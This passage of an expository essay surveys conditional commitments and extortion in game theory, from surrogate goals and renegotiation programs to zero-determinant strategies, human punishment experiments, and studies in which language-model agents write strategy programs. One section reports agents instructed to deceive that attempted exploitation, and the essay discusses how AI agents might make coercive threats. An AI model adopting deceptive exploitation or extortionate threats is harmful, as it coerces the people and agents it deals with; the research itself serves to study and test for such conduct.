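Suppose Bob expects Alice to accept the surrogate goal and makes his agent firmer, so that it gives in to only 30 percent of threats of either kind. Alice would now lose $25 on average by making a threat. She is worse off than before Bob adopted the surrogate goal, so Bob's changes are no longer a Pareto improvement. She might respond by refusing to recognise surrogate goals and continuing to threaten the advertisements, perhaps to build a reputation. Bob's expected loss would then be 0.3 × $200 + 0.7 × $500 = $410, which is more than the $320 he started with.

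Bob could reduce this risk by giving the agent its surrogate goal first and then letting it decide how firm to be. The agent would treat burned money as a real loss when making that decision. But Bob would also have to avoid relying on the surrogate goal in his own earlier decisions, and Alice would find that hard to check.

### Renegotiating after a clash

Programs that can read each other have another way to make failed bargaining less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) illustrates it with two people whose AI assistants are choosing a time to meet. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

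Being able to make conditional commitments doesn't guarantee agreement here. Each person may think that if they submit a program that always chooses their own favourite slot, the other's program will probably choose it too. If both act on this belief, their programs choose different slots and they never meet.

A renegotiation program adds a second chance. Its owner starts with a default program, which is whatever they would otherwise have submitted, and adds these steps:

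1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run the default program.
2. If it is, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If both renegotiation programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, carry it out.
4. Otherwise, do what the default program would have done.

If the two assistants clash over slots 1 and 2, for example, both might propose slot 3, which gives each person 1 instead of 0. After a refusal, these assistants go back to what their owners would have done anyway, unlike the programs that send an army.

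DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to lose by adding renegotiation to its program, provided the player is certain the other program won't punish the addition. That is, unless the two programs agree on an improvement, the other program must treat a renegotiation program just as it would treat the default program inside it. Under that condition, renegotiation either changes nothing or leaves both players at least as well off.

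The players still have to agree on an improvement, and this can restart the original dispute because the first player wants to renegotiate to slot 1 and the second to slot 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on what the other program would accept. If the sets overlap, the programs use a shared rule to choose an outcome from the overlap.

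Each person's program can safely include some outcomes that are no better for the other person than giving in completely. If the second person gives in and accepts slot 1, they get 1. Slot 3 also gives them 1, so the first person's program can include it too. The same reasoning applies to the second person's program, so both sets include slot 3.

This guarantees each player the lowest payoff they get in any efficient outcome, which is 1 for each person here. DiGiovanni and colleagues call these payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. They also show that the players may get no more than this. If the two people could toss a coin between slots 1 and 2, each would expect a payoff of 2, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

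The guarantee holds only if the players are certain that nobody will punish their programs for offering these extra outcomes. This is a strong assumption, because the offer changes what the other side loses by insisting on its demand. Suppose the second person would have accepted slot 1, giving the first person 3. With slot 3 available as a fallback, the second person gets 1 whether they accept slot 1 or insist on slot 2. If they insist, the first person's payoff falls from 3 to 1. The first person could offer the fallback only to programs that would have made the same demands without it, but would then need to verify what the other program would have done in a situation that never arose.

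The model also assumes that programs can read each other exactly, that they always finish running, and that everybody knows the payoffs. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave relaxing the assumptions about reading code to later work.

### Better than what?

Oesterheld himself points out a gap in the case for safe Pareto improvements. A change can be better than the default without being the best choice for someone who has other ways to commit. Suppose Bobbesia can't make commitments, but Aliceland can bind itself to sending its army whatever happens. Bobbesia's best reply is to hold back, so Aliceland gets 2, whereas it would expect only 1 under the safe Pareto improvement.

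Renegotiation programs partly address this gap because a player can add renegotiation to any program, including an aggressive one. But adding it leaves the aggressive program in place. If Aliceland's default is to demand the desert and Bobbesia's is to give in, the outcome is already efficient, so there is nothing to renegotiate.

Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a player who can make commitments often can't assume that others will accept an unfair result. They cite the Ultimatum Game, in which one person proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. A purely self-interested responder would accept almost any offer, but in experiments people often settle on an equal split. Other players may be committed to retaliating against unfair treatment, or may want a reputation for resisting coercion, while still welcoming a change that leaves them no worse off. By this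 argument, Aliceland has a reason to prefer the safe Pareto improvement only if Bobbesia can credibly threaten to retaliate.

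## What do people and AI agents do with these commitments?

If people reject unfair offers, as they often do in the Ultimatum Game, a player who commits to demanding nearly everything may end up with no deal. Whether extortion benefits the player who tries it therefore depends on how people respond, which experiments can measure. Much of the evidence comes from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a fixed rule for reacting to the previous round works as a conditional commitment.

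### A rule that takes three times as much

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can fix a linear relationship between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. They call rules with this property zero-determinant strategies, after the determinants in their proof. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the extortionate ones enforce this relationship:

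Row's average payoff − 1 = χ × (Column's average payoff − 1)

The 1 is the payoff from mutual defection. Row's gain over that payoff is always χ times Column's, where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1.

Suppose Row wants three times Column's gain. Row needs only four probabilities, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In this table, a player's surplus is the payoff in that round minus 1:

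| Previous round | Chance that Row cooperates next | Row's surplus | Column's surplus | Row's surplus minus 3 × Column's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 9/13 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Only Row cooperated | 0 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| Only Column cooperated | 7/13 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A short argument shows why these numbers work:

1. After each outcome, compare Row's chance of cooperating next with what Row just did, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. After mutual cooperation, the change is 9/13 − 1 = −4/13. After the other three outcomes, it is −13/13, 7/13 and 0.
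2. Each of these changes equals the last column of the table divided by 13.
3. Over a long game the changes must average out to zero, because Row's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever.
4. The last column must therefore average zero too, so Row's average surplus is three times Column's.

The argument doesn't depend on Column's strategy, so Column can influence how large both surpluses are but not the ratio between them. If Column always defects, both surpluses are zero in the long run. If Column always cooperates, Row cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average, which gives Row 3.73 and Column 1.91, the most Column can get.

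*Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) derives the scores when Row extorts and Column always cooperates. With an extortion factor of χ, Row gets 1 + 10χ/(2 + 3χ) and Column gets 1 + 10/(2 + 3χ). A factor of 16 reproduces the lopsided bargain of 4.2 and 1.2. As the factor grows, the scores approach 4.33 and 1, the same limits as in the one-shot game.

With a factor of 1, the same recipe gives the probabilities 1, 0, 1 and 0, which is tit for tat. So the best-known cooperative rule for this game differs from an extortionate one only in this factor.

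"Extortion" is a strong word for these rules, because Column can refuse by defecting, and Row then defects too, which is the default outcome. The rules would pass the return-to-default test, so experiments with them measure how people respond to greedy offers, not to threats of something worse than the default.

Row also needs some way to stay committed. If Column always cooperates, Row could raise its payoff from 3.73 to 5 a round by defecting. This temptation helps explain why *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds no Nash equilibrium that includes an extortioner. Two extortioners who meet also end up defecting permanently and get 1 each, while an unconditional cooperator who meets the extortioner in the table gets 1.91. Cooperators can therefore spread through a population of extortioners. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant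 strategies* (2013) finds that selection then favours "generous" strategies, which extortioners can't displace.

Press and Dyson noted that a player who understands what the other is doing can hold out for better terms, which turns the game into an Ultimatum Game. But extortion is hard to notice, because a human player sees only a series of moves, some of them random. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) examines how to tell from a rule's four probabilities whether it is extortionate. Someone who knows those probabilities and the payoffs can check for the proportional relationship in the table.

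### Do people give in?

For *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) recruited 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The students didn't know that they were playing against a program or how long the game would last. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, gives the payoffs as 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, the same proportions as the payoffs used here.

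The strongly extortionate program used the four probabilities in the table above. The mildly extortionate one had a factor of 1.5. The two generous programs took the payoff from mutual cooperation as their reference point. The strong version accepted a shortfall from it three times as large as the student's, and the mild version accepted one 1.5 times as large.

| Program | Students | Program's expected earnings per round against a full cooperator | Program's actual earnings per round |
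|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 16 | 37.3 cents | 19.2 cents |
| Mildly extortionate | 14 | 33.1 cents | 20.8 cents |
| Mildly generous | 14 | 30 cents | 23.5 cents |
| Strongly generous | 16 | 30 cents | 23.7 cents |

Both extortionate programs earned more than the students who played them. Students facing the strongly extortionate program made about 13 cents a round, based on their total earnings. But the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extortionate ones, because students cooperated in 67.7 percent of rounds with generous programs and 34.2 percent with extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 students facing generous ones.

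A student who cooperated 10 percent less often with the strongly extortionate program earned about 1.1 cents less per round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment of unfairness, and more than half of the participants said equality had influenced their decisions.

The programs differed in another way that makes this interpretation less certain. The generous programs began by cooperating and sometimes cooperated after mutual defection, whereas the extortionate ones began by defecting and never cooperated after mutual defection. A student who copied the program's last move would soon have ended up in lasting mutual defection with an extortionate program, without wanting to punish anyone. Many students played roughly like this, since they cooperated 81.1 percent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 percent of the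 time after it had defected. Some of what looks like punishment may have been ordinary reciprocity towards a program that never cooperated first.

### When extortion pays

A later experiment found the opposite. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people also played against extortionate and generous programs, but the extortionate ones earned more when the game was long enough and people knew their opponent was a computer. After some learning, people cooperated about equally often with both kinds of program. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

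Longer games gave people more time to discover that cooperating earned them more, and knowing that they faced a computer may have made them less eager to punish it. A reliable commitment device would create similar conditions, because the other party would know that resisting couldn't change the rule. The Kiel and Hamburg result is therefore weak reassurance about extortion by visible, binding programs.

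*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* found that, in 49-round games, extortion was profitable only when a player could earn a €10 bonus for outscoring the other. A victim's refusal lowers the extortioner's earnings but doesn't let the victim overtake it. An extortioner who also gains from being ahead can therefore tolerate more refusals than one who cares only about its own earnings.

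People also extort each other without a program doing it for them, especially when they have more power. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* let one member of each group replace another member after every ten rounds. Of the 29 people with this power, 13 behaved extortionately. They cooperated in 37.1 percent of rounds, while their partners cooperated in 59.2 percent. These 13 earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 cents for the 16 who had the same power and didn't extort. Their partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. The experiment didn't assign people to extort, so some of the difference could be because the extortioners had more compliant partners. But those partners plausibly complied because they could be replaced if they resisted.

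*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts made cooperation break down. This fits the theory that an extortioner without a binding device is believable only if it has no reason to change its behaviour once the other player gives in. A binding device would remove this requirement, and possibly much of the protection that people had in the games where extortion failed.

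Delegation can make extortion more common as well. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, groups elected representatives to decide how much to contribute towards a shared target. Voters favoured representatives who contributed less while getting the other groups to meet the target. People who would feel uncomfortable taking an unfair share may be happy to let someone else take it for them, and an AI agent could fill the same role.

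### Can groups cooperate without punishment?

Public goods experiments compare groups that can punish free riders with groups that can't, so they are relevant to Dafoe and colleagues' claim that cooperation often depends on the ability to coerce.

For their 2002 paper, *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had 240 students play a game in groups of four. Each student received 20 money units and decided how many to contribute to a common project. For each unit contributed, all four members received 0.4 units, so the group received 1.6 in total but the contributor lost 0.6. The students played with new people in every round, so they couldn't build relationships. In one condition, they could also pay 1 unit to reduce another member's earnings by 3 units after seeing everyone's contributions.

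In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, contributions declined without punishment, and about three quarters of the students gave 5 units or less in the last round. With punishment, contributions rose, and more than three quarters gave at least 15. Students punished others even though they would never meet the same person again, which Fehr and Gächter attribute to anger at free riders. Nobody committed in advance to punishing, but the prospect of punishment evidently had much the same effect as a threat.

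These results support Dafoe and colleagues' claim as it applies to strangers who have no contract. They don't show that punishment makes a group richer, because each use destroys 4 units in total. In *The long-run benefits of punishment* (2008), Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton found that when groups stayed together for 50 rounds, people rarely had to use punishment once they expected it, and the gains eventually outweighed the costs.

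People sometimes also punish those who cooperate. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar experiment with 1,120 participants in 16 cities, published in 2008 as *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*. In some cities, people punished high contributors as much as low contributors. In others, such as Boston and Melbourne, they punished almost only free riders. Where people punished high contributors often enough, this cancelled the benefit of allowing punishment. Such punishment was more common in countries with a weaker rule of law and weaker norms of civic cooperation. Whether the ability to punish favours cooperation therefore depends largely on what the people who have it want to punish.

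*Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, a 2009 study by David Rand, Anna Dreber and colleagues, compared rewards with punishment. In the study, 192 people played a public-goods game in stable groups of four for 50 rounds. After each round, participants could pay 4 units to take 12 from someone, to give someone 12, or to do either, depending on the condition. Rewards kept contributions as high as punishment did, and groups with rewards earned more.

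That comparison somewhat favors rewards, because a reward that costs the giver 4 and is worth 12 to the recipient creates wealth. Two people who reward each other in every round each gain 8 per round. In an earlier experiment by Sefton, Robert Shupp and James Walker, rewards only moved money from one person to another. People gave fewer rewards as the game went on, and contributions fell.

When rewards do create wealth, people can sanction free riders by withholding rewards from them, which leaves the free riders as well off as if nobody gave rewards. This is the otherwise clause of "I cooperate if you do" on a larger scale. The 2009 experiment suggests that such a mild sanction can sustain cooperation in small groups that stay together and have something valuable to exchange. Fehr and Gächter studied strangers who did not stay together and had nothing valuable to exchange.

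### Language models that write programs

Experiments with AI agents can reveal coercion only if the agents can coerce, and most designs so far give them few ways to do so.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested language models on writing programs that can read each other's code, the setting in which program equilibrium is possible. They first checked whether models could understand such programs. A model read the code of one of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether the strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the programs' names and comments were removed, and 84.2 percent when every identifier was scrambled. These are 2025 models, so the scores are best read as a record of when this ability appeared.

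Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten meta-rounds, both agents submitted a program, and the programs played ten rounds of a game. The agents could read each other's previous program before writing the next. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing of three kinds of agent. One kind was told to maximize its payoff, one to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and one to use deception where it helped.

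In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time. They inspected their opponent's code most in the first meta-round and much less afterwards, as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat. The agents could make the kind of conditional commitments that theorists study, but they mostly chose to react to past moves instead. This makes sense in a repeated game, where tit for tat already works. The result doesn't show what the same agents would write for a single encounter.

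The agents with deceptive instructions attempted exploitation most often, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate populations in which successful types become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of only deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 for a coin of their own colour and loses 2 when the other player takes one. The plain payoff maximizers took over in this game.

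This evidence covers exploitation better than threats. A program in the Prisoner's Dilemma couldn't threaten its opponent with anything worse than the default outcome, but it could have demanded a lopsided share, as Press and Dyson's rules do. The Coin Game leaves more room for threats, since a program might go out of its way to take the other player's coins after a refusal. But Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had another model, GPT-4o, sort the programs by five features: independent development, exploitation, countermeasures, imitation and feints. None of these distinguishes a threat from other ways of taking advantage of an opponent.

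*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* had language models repeatedly improve their programs in response to each other's code, using coordination games and a foraging task that rewards joint effort. The players' interests mostly coincide in such games, so a model has little reason to make threats.

### Agents that learn to commit

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, agents learn to make commitments by trial and error instead of writing programs. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself. The agents then see all the proposals and decide whether to commit. If they all commit, each must take the action it proposed; otherwise, each acts freely. Each agent learns what to propose, when to commit, and what to do without an agreement.

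Each agent is trained to maximize only its own long-run return, but the training method lets it account for how its proposals affect the others' willingness to agree. The paper proves that under this procedure, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma and is better for both players than any other equilibrium. It also reports that in several social dilemmas, these agents earned higher returns than agents that learned independently, offered each other payments under contracts, or followed a mediator's advice.

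This is encouraging evidence that selfish learning agents can use a device that requires consent, but it doesn't show that they would avoid threats, because the device can't enforce any. An agent's action after a refusal depends only on the current state of the game, not on who refused or what they turned down. An agent could still learn to hold out for a lopsided plan. Higher average returns wouldn't show whether it had, so a test would also have to compare how the agents divide the gains.

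### Strategies in plain language

Glass has players write their strategies in ordinary English instead of code. One player, the dictator, has an endowment of 60 and either shares it equally or keeps it all. The dictator's decision can depend on the text of the recipient's strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both texts and works out what the dictator's strategy requires.

Each of nine strategies played against every strategy, including itself. Payoffs rise less than proportionally with money, so a recipient gains about five times as much from half the endowment as the dictator loses by sharing it. A strategy called Mirror, which shares if the recipient would share with it, came first with 59.1 points. Always sharing scored 48.1 and always keeping everything scored 40.4. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each matched at least 96 percent of the original 81 decisions.

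Two copies of Mirror are circular in the same way as two players who each commit to matching the other. The model resolved the circularity in favour of sharing, partly because it associated such rules with tit for tat. A model that interprets commitments can settle questions the commitments leave open. This is convenient here, but both parties would have to trust the model's interpretation.

The second-placed strategy, Cooperation Coalition, keeps everything when it meets an unconditional sharer, because players who share with everybody help selfish players survive. The third, Chivalry, treats each player as that player would treat an unconditional sharer, so it keeps everything when it meets Cooperation Coalition. Both strategies reward cooperation, but they punish each other. Unconditional sharers nearly disappeared in 79.6 percent of the 2,000 populations that Glass simulated under strong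 selection. The most generous players were among those punished, as in Herrmann's experiment, but here the strategy's author had a reason for punishing them.

The tournament shows how well certain conditional rules do against each other, but not which rules AI agents would choose, since the models only interpreted existing strategies. In the dictator game, the recipient has no action to take and so can't threaten anybody. The dictator can only threaten to withhold a share, which a selfish dictator would do anyway.

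### Could these experiments have found threats?

Glass also describes *CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark by Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues that tests language models in social dilemmas with repetition, reputations, mediators or binding contracts. *CoopEval* reports that models with stronger reasoning defect more readily when they play only once. This suggests that better reasoning alone doesn't produce cooperation, so the choice of commitment device matters more.

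Actual threats appear in the surrogate-goal experiments by Oesterheld and colleagues, but the researchers chose those threats, and the models only had to respond.

| Study | Could agents commit to doing something worse than the default? | Did they? | Could the design have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Not in the Prisoner's Dilemma; possibly in the Coin Game | Exploitation and feints appeared; threats had no category | Only by rereading the programs |
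| *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* | No, because commitments needed everyone's consent | No | No |
| Glass | No, because a dictator could only share or keep the money | No | No |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | Only the threateners in the researchers' scenarios could | The researchers wrote the threats | No, it tested responses |

None of these studies shows that AI agents avoid coercive commitments when they would benefit from making them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's design could test this with one extra action, such as an option to burn the other player's barn that also hurts the player who uses it. Researchers could then look for programs that burn the barn only if the opponent, according to its code, will refuse a demand. They could check each program by running it against both a compliant and a defiant opponent. Both are necessary because the victim of a successful threat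 gives in and the barn never burns, so the moves alone don't reveal the threat.
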